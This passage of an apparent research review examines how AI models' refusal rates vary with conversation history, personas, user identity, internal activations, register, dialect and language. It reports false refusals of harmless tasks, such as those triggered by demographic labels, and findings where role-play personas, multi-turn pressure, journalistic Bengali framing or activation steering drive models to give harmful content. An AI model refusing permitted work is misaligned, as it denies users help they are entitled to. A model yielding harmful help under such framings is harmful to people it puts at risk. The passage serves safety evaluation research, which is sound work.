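In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), safety was the only dimension with a coefficient below 0.80, at 0.60. The raters agreed well enough, so the paper attributes the low value to models scoring near the maximum. *Safety Under Scaffolding* estimated a coefficient of 0.251 for five models. The variance component for models was 0.00069, a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, so the models' averages differed little. Reporting components as standard deviations in percentage points,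 alongside the coefficient, lets readers see whether a low value comes from similar models or from unstable scores.

### A recurring interaction is a stable profile

A G study with random conditions may count perfectly repeatable interaction as error. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to score the reliability of a pseudo-scientific statement about human populations. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on its website and never refused through the API. This behaviour is predictable if the interface is known, but an average refusal rate across the two interfaces would describe neither.

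In a contrasting case from the same study, GPT-5.1 Chat, accessed through the API, refused in 6 of 20 runs on one date and 3 of 20 on a later date, even with the temperature at zero. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, so it isn't good evidence that the model changed.

Distinguishing a profile from noise requires testing each model more than once in each condition. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) measured each model's pattern of preferences across outcomes and used repeated runs to separate that pattern from chance. It also tested whether the pattern survived a change of measuring instrument. An evaluator could similarly test whether a model that is unusually permissive under a certain persona remains so with new requests and another judge.

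Large interactions between model and context are common outside refusal. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measured 11 traits in nine models across five deployment contexts, and these interactions accounted for 19.8% of the variance in the traits. Agreement between the models' rankings in different contexts, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.90 for surprise but 0.36 for fear. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) found that nine models had reproducible behavioural profiles that changed with the setting, such as giving advice or carrying out a task. The correlation between a model's profiles in different settings averaged 0.76 and ranged from 0.37 to 0.97.

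In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 58.8% of the total random variance in safety scores. Much of this could reflect stable differences in where each model is safer, with some models doing better on one type of problem and others on another. An overall safety index would hide these differences by averaging across benchmarks.

### How earlier messages affect refusal

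The cleanest way to measure the effect of a conversation is to keep the final request the same and change only what comes before it. Jordan (2026) did this in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, using nine models, 60 requests and ten repeats of each combination. The requests asked for a negative opinion about an institution, so they were much milder than those in most safety benchmarks.

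All nine models were less likely to comply with the request after first answering a harmless factual question on the same topic, by an average of 17.8 percentage points. The size of the drop varied widely. When the request came first, Claude Opus 5 complied 29.3% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 29.8% of the time, but after the harmless question their rates were 10.8% and 0.3%. An earlier refusal in the conversation made some model families more compliant and others less. Conversation history therefore changes compliance on average, and its effect depends strongly on the model. This evidence is limited, though, because the requests all belong to one narrow type and Jordan chose them partly because Opus 5 sometimes refused them.

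Other studies follow a conversation from turn to turn. Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, wrote 500 three-turn conversations in which a user with a serious medical condition says they plan to treat themselves. Eight models received the same user messages at temperature zero. The models gave usable medication guidance, which the study counted as unsafe compliance, in 26.4% of responses at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third. A language model judged the responses, and its labels matched those of two physicians 94.3% of the time.

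Among conversations that began with a safe response, 61.4% later contained an unsafe one. Grok 4.3 had the lowest share, at 24.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 96.2%. Models that gave more unsafe responses at the first turn also tended to turn unsafe more often after a safe start, with a rank correlation of 0.81, but 4 of the 28 pairs of models changed order between the two rankings. The unsafe rate fell at the third turn, which is evidence against a simple decline in safety as conversations get longer. The user asked a different question at each turn, so the differences between turns reflect the questions as well as the conversation history.

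Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, simulated 5,970 conversations between 14 models and users whose requests look harmful but have an innocent purpose. When users explained their purpose, models gave more of the harmless information the users needed, but also more harmful content. The share of conversations with a harmful response rose from an average of 13% at the first turn to 42% over the whole conversation.

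Part of this rise occurs because the figure for a whole conversation uses its most harmful response, and conversations contained four responses on average. If each response independently had the same chance of being harmful as the model's first one, about 40% of four-response conversations would contain a harmful response. But the number of responses cannot explain the differences between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 7.9% to 12.2%, while Qwen3-Next-80B went from 9.4% to 65.0%. Harmfulness also rose less in conversations of the same lengths without an explanation. On a five-point scale, the worst response was on average 0.65 points more harmful than the first without an explanation, and 1.46 points more harmful with one.

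Zheng and colleagues conclude that a firm refusal at the first turn is a poor guide to the safety of the whole conversation, although first-turn safety clearly predicted later safety in their own regression. Across the 14 models, the rank correlation between the two harmful-response rates is about 0.64, by this report's calculation. A first-turn test therefore helps rank models, but gives little indication of how safe each one is in longer conversations.

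Longer interactions do not always lower refusal. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn tests of eight models that could use software tools. Refusal rates differed by 6.3 points on average, with four models refusing more in the multi-turn test and four refusing less, though the two tests also differed in other ways. The decline is clearer when the user keeps pressing for harmful content. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that safe responses became rarer as such conversations went on.

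OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long ones. It later reported that an updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder.

Emotional context can make models more cautious. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), adding a mental health disclosure to the user's profile tended to increase refusals of harmful tasks, and for several models it increased refusals of harmless tasks too. *EmoRSS* (2026) studies false refusal with tighter controls, pairing each of 512 requests with an otherwise identical version that begins with a statement of distress.

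Some dependence on conversational state is deliberate. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates that help ChatGPT detect risk that emerges over several messages. A model that responded to each request without regard to what the user had just said would be less safe.

No published study appears to have fitted a latent state-trait model to refusal. *Safety Under Scaffolding* uses the closest method, a generalizability study, but has no component for conversational state. Jordan's experiment is the closest in design because it combines several models, requests and histories with repeated runs. Its data could support a rough estimate of the trait and state components, although with nine models the trait estimate would be very uncertain.

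### Stability of personas and of people

In a second experiment, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had models keep up their ADHD personas for 18 turns of neutral conversation. The models' own questionnaire answers hardly changed. Three of the seven models also rated the messages, and their average rating of the high-symptom persona fell by 3.5 points on the 36-point scale between turns 6 and 18. A persona's effect on refusal might fade in the same way, but the experiment did not measure refusal. The gap between the two measures is a reason to test a model's behaviour directly rather than rely on its self-reports.

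*PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that models' answers to a personality questionnaire changed when the prompt described a location or a life event. The size of the change also depended on the software around the model. GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score typically fell by about 2 points when the model answered directly, but by nearly 20 for several locations when it ran inside AutoGen, a framework for building AI agents.

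In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) applied state-trait ideas to human users rather than models. They took three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, each post from a different community, and scored them on 26 psychological scales. The average intraclass correlation was about 0.27, meaning lasting differences between users accounted for about 27% of the variance. They attribute the other 73% to state.

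That 73% also contains measurement error, as Harry and Feng later noted. The error could be large, because Harry and colleagues scored each post by two methods, and within a single scale the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.06 on average. They attributed this to differences in calibration, but a correlation does not fall just because one method scores higher or over a wider range than the other. The methods agreed much better on a post's overall pattern across the 26 scales, with an average correlation of 0.71.

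Even a perfect estimate for Reddit users would not give the trait share for a model's refusals. The Reddit estimate describes how much people's writing varies between communities, while a model's share depends on which models an evaluator compares and in which conversations. Harry and Feng studied whether language models can simulate people realistically. They found that models with fixed personas made each simulated person behave almost identically in every situation, far more consistently than real people do. A model that is too consistent when imitating a person can still change its refusals sharply after one harmless question.

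## How much personas change refusal

Personas accounted for about two thirds of the variance in unsafe compliance across the four models that Li and colleagues tested. Other studies have found much smaller effects, partly because "persona" can mean a prompt that tells the model to play a character, describes the user, or asks what a third person would think. The effect also depends on whether the requests are harmful or harmless.

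### Demographic labels and false refusal

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how often demographic labels cause false refusals by giving 16 open-weight models three harmless tasks. The models judged whether a text was polite, whether a text was offensive, and whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither (natural language inference).

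Each prompt asked how one of 15 personas would label the text, without giving that identity to the model or the user. The personas were defined by gender, race, religion or disability, such as "a Muslim person" or "an able-bodied person". Nine paraphrases combined three ways of asking with three response formats: a free answer, the label alone, or the label alone with an instruction to pick one of the options.

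Testing every text with every persona and paraphrase would take 135 prompts per text. The team instead used Monte Carlo sampling, drawing ten combinations of persona and paraphrase at random for each text. This gave 30,000 prompts for inference, 50,000 for politeness and 47,010 for offensiveness. Random draws spread the paraphrases and texts about evenly over the personas, so differences between personas' average refusal rates should not come from either. However, no text appears with all 15 personas, which makes it harder to see how a change of persona affects a particular text.

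The models ran at temperature zero, and responses that began with a phrase like "I cannot" counted as refusals. The average false refusal rate was 1.37% for inference, 5.64% for politeness and 14.68% for offensiveness. The team also ran the offensiveness task without naming a persona. Nearly all the refusals disappeared in some models, but Llama2-13B still refused most of the time.

| Model | False refusals with a persona (%) | Without a persona (%) |
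|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 87.36 | 74.98 |
| Llama3-8B | 23.45 | 9.37 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 17.27 | 0.00 |
| Gemma2-9B | 13.18 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues ranked the sources of false refusal with an index based on the Wasserstein distance. The index measures how far the refusal rate for a particular model, task, persona or paraphrase typically lies from the overall rate. The choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the paraphrase. In a logistic regression, the odds of refusal were about 14 times as high for "a Black person" and about nine times as high for "a White person" as for "an atheist".

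The choice of model ranks as the largest source of variation in refusal largely because of two Llama 2 models from 2023. Averaged over the three tasks, refusal rates have a standard deviation of 13.9 percentage points across models and about 3 points across personas. Without the two Llama 2 models, the standard deviation across models falls to 3.4 points. The standard deviation across personas would probably fall too, because Llama models reacted most strongly to the racial labels.

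The team also concluded that personas matter less as models become more capable. The newer Llama and Qwen models refused less, but capability may not be the reason. Llama3.2-1B, with only about a billion parameters, refused 1.90% of the offensiveness prompts, far less than Llama2-13B. Among the Gemma models, refusals rose from 0.19% for Gemma-7B to 13.18% for Gemma2-9B. A persona also has little room to change the false refusal rate of a model that almost never refuses harmless requests. One version of the abstract adds that earlier work had overestimated persona effects, but Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues left that sentence out of the abstract published in November 2025.

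Some of these refusals may not be false, because a model that declines to guess what "a Black person" would find offensive may be avoiding a stereotype rather than refusing to classify the text. The counting rule also treated responses that began with "No," as refusals, but "no" can be an answer to many of the prompts, which asked questions like "would a Muslim person classify this text as...". The prompts without a persona asked for the label directly, so this mistake could exaggerate the effect of adding a persona. About 99% of the offensiveness refusals by Qwen1.5-32B and Gemma2-9B came from prompts that allowed a free answer. The paraphrase therefore almost entirely determined whether these two models refused, even though it ranked last on average.

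### Why the persona share differs between studies

Li and colleagues measured unsafe compliance, while Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues measured false refusal. Rates of unsafe compliance went as high as 53.3%, which left plenty of room for a persona to change them. In the false refusal study, 11 of the 16 models had an average rate below 3%.

The personas also differed in content. A system prompt that describes someone as careless or manipulative suggests how that character would treat a harmful request, while a label like "a Christian person" does not. With the label, the model only had to predict that person's opinion. The character descriptions were also deliberately extreme.

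The choice of models widened the gap further. The four models that Li and colleagues tested had fairly similar averages, so the model could not account for much of the variance. In the study by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, the models' average refusal rates over the three tasks ranged from zero to about 45%. Their index also considers one factor at a time and has no separate term for interactions, such as a persona's effect varying by model. For example, "a Black person" produced an average refusal rate of 47.85% in the Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 models and 9.37% in the Gemma 2 models.

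Measuring how much each of these differences matters would require testing both sets of personas on the same models, with both harmful and harmless requests. Until then, we can't assume that either study's ranking of model and persona holds under the other's conditions.

### Characters given to the model

A persona can raise refusal as well as lower it. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave personas to seven models and found that the models sometimes refused to adopt them. The average refusal rate was 12.09% for Adolf Hitler, 10.53% for a person with a fascist ideology, 9.02% for a Black person and 4.31% for a white person. A developer might want a model to decline to play Hitler, but the difference between the Black and white personas is hard to justify.

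With harmful requests, the larger risk is that the persona lowers refusal. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B on 1,100 combinations of a persona prompt and a harmful question. The models gave harmful responses to 65.3% to 88.5% of the combinations, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% of the questions alone. A language model judged the responses, and it agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

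These figures are closer to a worst case than an average for role-play, because the prompts came from an existing set whose personas were chosen because they were likely to comply. An evaluator could use the figures to argue that a model fails under some personas, but not to estimate how often it fails in ordinary apps.

### Whether a role changes conduct or only voice

A model can speak like a villain and still refuse harmful requests. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test, Personascope, that scores persona-adoption depth and value drift separately, each from 0 to 1. Persona-adoption depth is how fully the model claims to be the character, including when the user asks it to step out of the role. Value drift is how far the character moves the model's behaviour towards harm. It combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to moral questions and one test of whether the model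 claims knowledge the character could not have, so it is broader than a refusal rate.

The team had GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B take on the personas of Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Curie. They set up each persona with a system prompt or with examples in the conversation, and for GPT-4.1 they also used fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). The table gives the scores for GPT-4.1 as Voldemort.

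| Source of the persona | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt that asks for answers in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| System prompt with only the name | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Fine-tuning that a special tag activates | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| 32 examples in the conversation | 0.48 | 0.09 |

The first two rows show how much the wording of a persona prompt can matter. With only the name, GPT-4.1 still largely spoke as Voldemort, but its value drift was less than a third of the 0.64 measured with the original prompt. Three other prompts that asked it to stay in character gave value drift close to the original, between 0.56 and 0.66. The label "Voldemort" is therefore too vague to describe a test condition, and evaluators should publish the prompt's wording or test several versions.

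Other personas changed the model's voice without changing its conduct much. GPT-4o adopted a mystical persona called Spiral with a depth of 0.81 and still refused all 40 harmful requests. No configuration combined shallow adoption with high value drift, so deep adoption may be necessary for a large change in conduct, but it clearly isn't sufficient. The Curie persona also combined deep adoption with almost no drift, but this is weaker evidence because value drift counts only changes towards harm, and nothing about Curie suggests harmful behaviour.

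The effect of a character also depends on the model. With the same Voldemort system prompt, adoption depth was 0.96 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude seldom refused the questions about its identity and usually answered them as an assistant.

Most of these scores are based on eight samples per question, and GPT-4.1 judged all the responses, including its own. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rejudged four of the Voldemort configurations, their order stayed the same and the highest value drift fell only from 0.64 to 0.58. The wording of the test questions made a bigger difference. On one measure of how far the model explained away facts that did not fit the character, replacing a leading question with an open one lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.55.

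### Identities attributed to the user

A description of the user might reasonably change a response. A nurse who asks about a drug overdose may need more detail than a teenager. But the model usually cannot check the description, and some traits, such as race, should not affect whether it answers.

*Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan et al., 2024) is an early test of how descriptions of the user affect refusal in Llama 2 13B. The model refused every request in an original set of harmful requests, so the team reworded them and held out 100 for evaluation. With no description of the user, the model answered or showed willingness to answer 39% of those 100. The team then put about 100 first-person statements before each request to describe the user as, for example, curious, selfish or law-abiding. Most of the antisocial descriptions lowered this rate. Of the four prosocial descriptions, only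 curiosity raised it significantly.

The descriptions also made the model refuse more of the requests that the rewording had made harmless, so some of the change was a general increase in caution. The labels were rather unreliable, because human raters agreed only moderately about which responses were harmful (0.415, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

In a later study, *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that user identity had a large effect on how often one of two models refused harmless prompts. They asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to complete 2,219 sentence fragments from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Gemma's estimated refusal rate was 7.5 percentage points higher for the Black profile than for the white one, and 1.8 points lower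 for the Singaporean one. Qwen never refused. Refusals were much rarer when dialect, rather than a stated profile, signalled the user's identity.

Few of Gemma's refusals look like safety decisions. Only 38 of the 1,743 non-compliant responses explicitly declined the request. The rest were evasions, such as requests for the full prompt. Haq and Saldías attribute them to safety filters, but a request for the rest of a half-sentence prompt may only mean that Gemma misunderstood the task. The racial difference would still be harmful in that case, because the Black profile received less help.

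Adding any profile had a larger effect than changing the race within it. Gemma evaded about 28% of the prompts with the Black profile, an average of 19% with the other two, and 4% with no profile. The profile also came with the sentence "I need help with this", which could have encouraged a conversational reply. A neutral description would have helped separate the effect of an identity from the effect of added text. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used one for this purpose, describing a user who prefers coffee to tea.

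Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used stronger controls in *CompAIssionate Other*. They added one sentence disclosing an identity to social media posts from people in distress, many of whom expressed suicidal thoughts. They tested the same posts with nine marginalised identities, four majority identities, the neutral disclosures "student" and "teacher", and no disclosure. Six models responded under two system prompts. The researchers defined refusal broadly, to include generic reassurance that could follow almost any post.

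In the combined results for the posts about suicide, refusal differed little between majority and marginalised identities. The content of the responses differed more, with several models more likely to attribute the person's distress to hardship connected with a marginalised identity, even though the post did not link the two. Refusal rates can therefore be stable across user identities while answers become less accurate for some users.

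These studies give no reason to expect one general effect of user identity on refusal. They cover harmful requests, sentence completion and emotional support, and each defined refusal differently. Only *Who's asking?* measured harmful requests, and it mainly tested one model from 2023.

### How personas affect refusal inside the model

Researchers have also looked for the link between persona and refusal in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. If a persona changes these activations in a way that affects refusal, that would help explain why the same model behaves differently between conversations.

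Lu and colleagues recorded the activations of their three models in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and when the models answered as ordinary assistants. They subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the assistant to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it measures how close its current activations are to those of its usual assistant behaviour. The main way the roles differed from each other was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

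The team then tested whether this position predicts harmful responses. In the first turn of a conversation, the model played one of the 275 roles and answered a question unrelated to the role or to the later request. In the second turn, it received one of 440 harmful questions. The further the model was from the assistant end in the first turn, the more often it gave a harmful response in the second, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

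Squaring these correlations shows that the position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variance in harmful responses. Much of the rest could come from the character itself. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful responses. Positions near the assistant end rarely led to harmful responses.

When the team kept the activations of Qwen and Llama from moving too far from the assistant end, harmful responses to the persona prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on four tests of other abilities. This is evidence that the position of the activations helps cause harmful responses as well as predicting them.

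In longer conversations, a model's position depended mainly on the latest user message, which predicted 53% to 77% of the variance in that position but only about 10% of the variance in its change since the previous response. Conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI moved the models away from the assistant end, while coding and writing tasks mostly kept them near it. Those conversations had at most 15 turns. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that drift from the assistant's usual manner in much longer coding sessions was common among 23 models but varied greatly between them.

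Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, studied the connection between persona and refusal more directly in two smaller models. They identified a direction in the activations for a "compliant" persona and another for refusal, and tested the models on 313 harmful requests. Strengthening the compliant persona lowered the refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen2.5-7B.

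About 42% of Llama's responses complied with the request, while 56% were incoherent or gave only partial information. Most of the requests that Llama stopped refusing did not get usable harmful answers, so an evaluator who looked only at the refusal rate would overestimate the increase in harm.

Zhong and Li argue that the persona acts late in the model's processing, after the model has computed that it should refuse. The persona and refusal directions were nearly unrelated, so the persona did not simply cancel the refusal signal. Adding the refusal signal late partly restored refusal, but adding it early did not.

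They also removed the persona component after adding it. In Llama, removing it at the point where they had added it restored refusal to 96.8%, but this mostly just undid the addition. Removing it slightly later was a more informative test, and restored refusal to 85.9%, while removing a random direction at that point left refusal at 1.6%. It is uncertain how far this applies to ordinary characters, because the team built the persona direction from instructions about being compliant, which is already close to the opposite of refusing.

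The model's representation of the user may affect refusal in a similar way. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that changing this representation inside Llama 2 13B affected refusals more than written descriptions of the user did. The change had a much larger effect on responses to harmful requests than to harmless ones. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* (2026) divides the user's represented characteristics into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief. Each corresponds to a small group of related directions in the activations, and a prompt's position along these directions predicts whether the model will refuse it.

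These experiments suggest a mechanism for the state component of a refusal score. A model's parameters stay the same between conversations, but a prompt changes its activations, and some of those changes make refusal more or less likely. The same mechanism could produce an interaction between model and persona if one prompt shifts two models' activations by different amounts. The mechanism alone is not enough to estimate how large the state component is in ordinary use, because that depends on the prompts people write.

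A persona from fine-tuning is different because it changes the model's parameters and is present in every later conversation. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject and found that unsafe advice increased on other subjects in a fairly predictable way. In terms of latent state-trait theory, the training changed the trait. Evaluators should therefore treat a fine-tuned version as a separate model, not as the original under another persona.

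## How much register, dialect and language change refusal

Even without a persona, one user might write to a chatbot in the formal language of a newspaper, another in slang, and a third in a language that the model handles poorly. Researchers have measured how each of these affects a model's responses, but a change of register often brings other changes, such as a different reason for asking.

### Formal and colloquial Bengali

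*Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of register with BanglaSafe, a Bengali benchmark. Bengali suits this because its formal and everyday varieties differ in vocabulary and grammar. The 879 prompts cover 17 kinds of harm, including dowry violence and fraud against users of mobile payment apps. A native speaker wrote 309 of the prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the other 570, and native speakers reviewed them line by line.

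The prompts present the same harmful acts under five conditions. Eighteen models answered each prompt once, at temperature zero and with no system prompt, producing 15,822 responses. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the responses into four categories. A refusal declines the request, and a policy response discusses only laws or institutions. A partly unsafe response describes harmful methods in general terms, while an unsafe one gives details that someone could use directly.

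| Condition | How the request is presented | Unsafe or partly unsafe (%) | Unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | A direct question | 50.4 | 18.7 |
| Institutional English | A researcher's question | 53.4 | 20.8 |
| Formal Bengali | A journalist's investigation | 63.3 | 13.5 |
| Colloquial Bengali | A request for help from a friend | 45.8 | 7.7 |
| Institutional Bengali | An official's case file | 55.7 | 14.0 |

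On matched requests, the rate of unsafe or partly unsafe responses was 17.0 percentage points higher in formal Bengali than in colloquial Bengali, and 17 of the 18 models had a higher rate in formal Bengali. If only fully unsafe responses are counted, the gap shrinks to about six points, and the rate in formal Bengali is lower than in plain English.

Counting only refusals would have missed many of the safe responses. GPT-5-mini refused 9.2% of the requests, but gave policy responses to another 49.4%.

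Islam and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 15.2 to 18.8 points for the gap. That is about the width to expect if the 3,132 pairs of responses were independent, but they come from only 18 models and 174 requests. Treating the models as a sample from a larger group widens the interval to about 13 to 22 points. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of models, but its size is less certain than the published interval implies.

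### Register and purpose change together

Islam and colleagues describe the gap as "arising purely from natural variation in writing style". But the formal prompts also present the request as journalism, while the colloquial ones present it as a personal problem and mix in more English.

The models' responses suggest that the stated purpose matters. One member of the team read 200 unsafe or partly unsafe responses to formal prompts, taken from the models and kinds of harm with the highest rates. Of these, 194 were written like newspaper investigations, often with invented bylines and section headings. In one published example, Grok 4.3 answered a formal request after describing the user's goal as raising awareness, but refused the colloquial version. Islam and colleagues attribute the gap to models treating the formal prompts as journalism tasks, an explanation that concerns purpose at least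 as much as style.

In the two English conditions, the user's stated purpose could change a model's responses substantially without any change of language. Presenting the user as a researcher raised the average rate of unsafe or partly unsafe responses by only about three percentage points, but the rate rose from 57.8% to 97.0% for GPT-4.1-mini and fell from 89.0% to 44.2% for Gemma-3-12B.

To separate the effect of register from that of purpose, an evaluator would need to write four versions of each request, combining formal or colloquial language with a journalistic or personal purpose. All four combinations occur in real life, since a reporter can text a colleague in slang and someone with a personal problem can write a formal letter. The effect of register would be the average difference in refusal rate between formal and colloquial versions with the same purpose, and the effect of purpose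 could be calculated the same way by comparing the two purposes within each register.

BanglaSafe contains only the formal journalistic version and the colloquial personal one, so the difference between them combines the effects of register and purpose. A gap of 17 points could come entirely from register, or 2 points could come from register and 15 from purpose, and the published data aren't enough to determine which. The comparison between plain English and formal Bengali has the same problem, because it switches from a direct question to a journalist's investigation as well as changing the language.

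The evaluator should also include harmless requests in all four versions. If a model refuses more harmful requests in slang, it might be better at recognising harm in that register, or it might refuse slang more often whether or not the request is harmful. BanglaSafe has no harmless requests, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. *Mood Matters* (2026) is closer to the right design, though it studies grammar instead of register. A language model rewrote 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on related subjects in seven grammatical forms, with instructions to keep the intent the same, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

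Sampling several responses per prompt would also help. BanglaSafe has only one response per prompt. This hardly affects its averages over thousands of responses, but it means we can't tell how often a model would switch between refusal and compliance on the same request at an ordinary sampling temperature.

### How the labels affect the gap

Two native speakers independently labelled 300 of the responses. Their agreement on whether a response was at least partly unsafe was moderate, with a kappa of 0.586, but fell to 0.286 when they chose among all four categories. Claude's agreement with them was similar, at 0.666 with one annotator and 0.557 with the other. The four-way labels are therefore too unreliable to distinguish partly unsafe from fully unsafe responses.

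Random labelling errors would tend to make the gap look smaller, but errors that depend on the register are a bigger concern. Under a special rule in the judge's instructions, a response written as a news article counts as partly unsafe, not as a policy response, if it names tactics or channels. Real newspapers print such articles, and someone who considered them acceptable would find a smaller gap between the two registers.

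Other automated judges gave different gaps. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, OpenAI's open-weight safety classifier, flagged 74.4% of the responses to formal Bengali and 53.3% of those to colloquial Bengali, a gap of 21 points. Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged 22.4% and 20.1%, a gap of 2 points.

Llama Guard 4's results are weak evidence against the gap, though, because its agreement with Claude was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.014). Islam and colleagues attribute this to a stricter threshold for calling something unsafe. That can't be the whole explanation, because if Llama Guard 4 had flagged only responses that Claude also considered at least partly unsafe, the kappa would have been about 0.27.

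Gemini 3.1 Pro also rejudged every response. Its overall rate was 50.0%, compared with Claude's 53.6%. The two judges' rates for the 18 models had a correlation of 0.989, so the choice between them should have little effect on how the models rank. The published comparison doesn't give Gemini's rates for each condition.

### Rankings across registers and languages

The published rates for 18 models under five conditions are enough for a simple G study. Models account for about 76% of the variance, conditions for 3%, and the residual for 21%. As standard deviations, these are about 29, 5 and 15 percentage points. The models' share is large because their overall rates range from 3.9% for Llama-3.2-3B to 89.5% for Mistral-Medium-3. The residual is mostly a real interaction between model and condition, because the choice of items should add only about three points to it.

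Most models' refusal rates changed similarly between formal and colloquial Bengali. The rates in the two registers have a correlation of 0.97, so testing in either one would rank the models in nearly the same order, but a claim about how often a particular model refuses would still require testing in both.

The correlation between models' rates in plain English and formal Bengali is only 0.70. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 14.5% in plain English to 87.9% in formal Bengali, while Gemma-3-27B fell from 90.8% to 86.8%. Gemini would therefore look much safer than Gemma in a plain English test, but a formal Bengali test would show almost no difference. The average increase of 13 points describes most models poorly, since the median increase was about 6 points and six of the 18 models had lower rates in formal Bengali.

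Rates may be higher in Bengali because safety training rarely covers local terms for crimes. Islam and colleagues searched 80,587 prompts from twelve English safety datasets for 20 terms associated with harms in Bangladesh and found a single match, the word "dowry". But these datasets are public, and companies may train their models on others. Missing vocabulary also can't easily explain the difference between formal and colloquial Bengali, since prompts in both registers use the local terms.

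### When a model can't write the language well

A model that is poor at writing a language may fail to give harmful help simply because it can't produce a useful answer. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) found this in Hausa, a major West African language. Every version of the model the researchers tested had a refusal rate near the maximum, including the base model without their safety training, which appeared safe because it couldn't produce fluent Hausa.

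One remedy is to count irrelevant answers separately, as *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, does. Models often refused close to half of its harmless prompts, and refusal rates did not differ clearly between English and the African languages. Irrelevant answers, however, were more common in the African languages. A two-way label would have to count these answers as either refusals or compliance, and either choice could create a false difference in safety between languages.

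False refusals also don't account for all the usefulness that models lose through safety training in different languages. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared models with and without safety training. On OR-Bench-Hard, whose harmless requests look especially suspicious, changes in false refusal closely tracked the differences between languages in this loss of usefulness. On the easier OR-Bench and XSTest benchmarks, they explained much less of the differences. Two languages can therefore have similar refusal rates while speakers of one get worse answers.

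### Dialect and stated identity

Dialect can suggest who a user is without the user saying so. Haq and Saldías, who found in an experiment that user profiles had large effects on Gemma-3-12B, also tested dialect. They removed the profile and wrote the instruction in standard American English, African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The sentence fragment that the model had to complete was always in standard English.

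They concluded that dialect gets past a model's safeguards, and reported that the odds of refusal were 99.88% lower when identity was implied than when the user stated it. The change is much smaller in percentage points. Gemma failed to complete 22.8% of the prompts with a stated identity and 3.6% of those without one, a difference of about 19 points.

These two rates give a fall in the odds of about 87%. The 99.88% comes from a statistical model that gives each prompt its own baseline and estimates the change in odds for a single prompt. Because Gemma's tendency to refuse varied enormously between prompts, that change can be far larger than the change in the average. The 99.88% is therefore a poor guide to how many more users would get an answer.

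The comparison also doesn't isolate dialect, because the group with implied identities includes standard English with no profile. Among the three instructions without a profile, Gemma failed to complete 4.5% of the prompts in standard English, 5.4% in AAVE and 0.8% in Singlish. Nearly all of the 19-point drop came from removing the profile.

Even the result for Singlish depends on one sentence, because Haq and Saldías wrote only one instruction for each dialect. The instructions also differ in more than dialect. For example, the AAVE and Singlish versions mention needing help, while the standard version doesn't. Testing several instructions per dialect, preferably written by native speakers, would show whether Singlish or that particular wording caused the difference.

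All the prompts were also harmless, and Haq and Saldías leave the question of malicious requests to future research.

Dialect had a similarly small effect in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), which asked models to judge people's traits from their tweets. Llama-3.1-8B refused 42% of prompts when the tweet was in AAVE and 39% when it was in standard English. The task format had a much larger effect, since the model refused only 11% of pairs when asked to compare a tweet in each dialect side by side. The other two models almost never refused.

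### Politeness and tone

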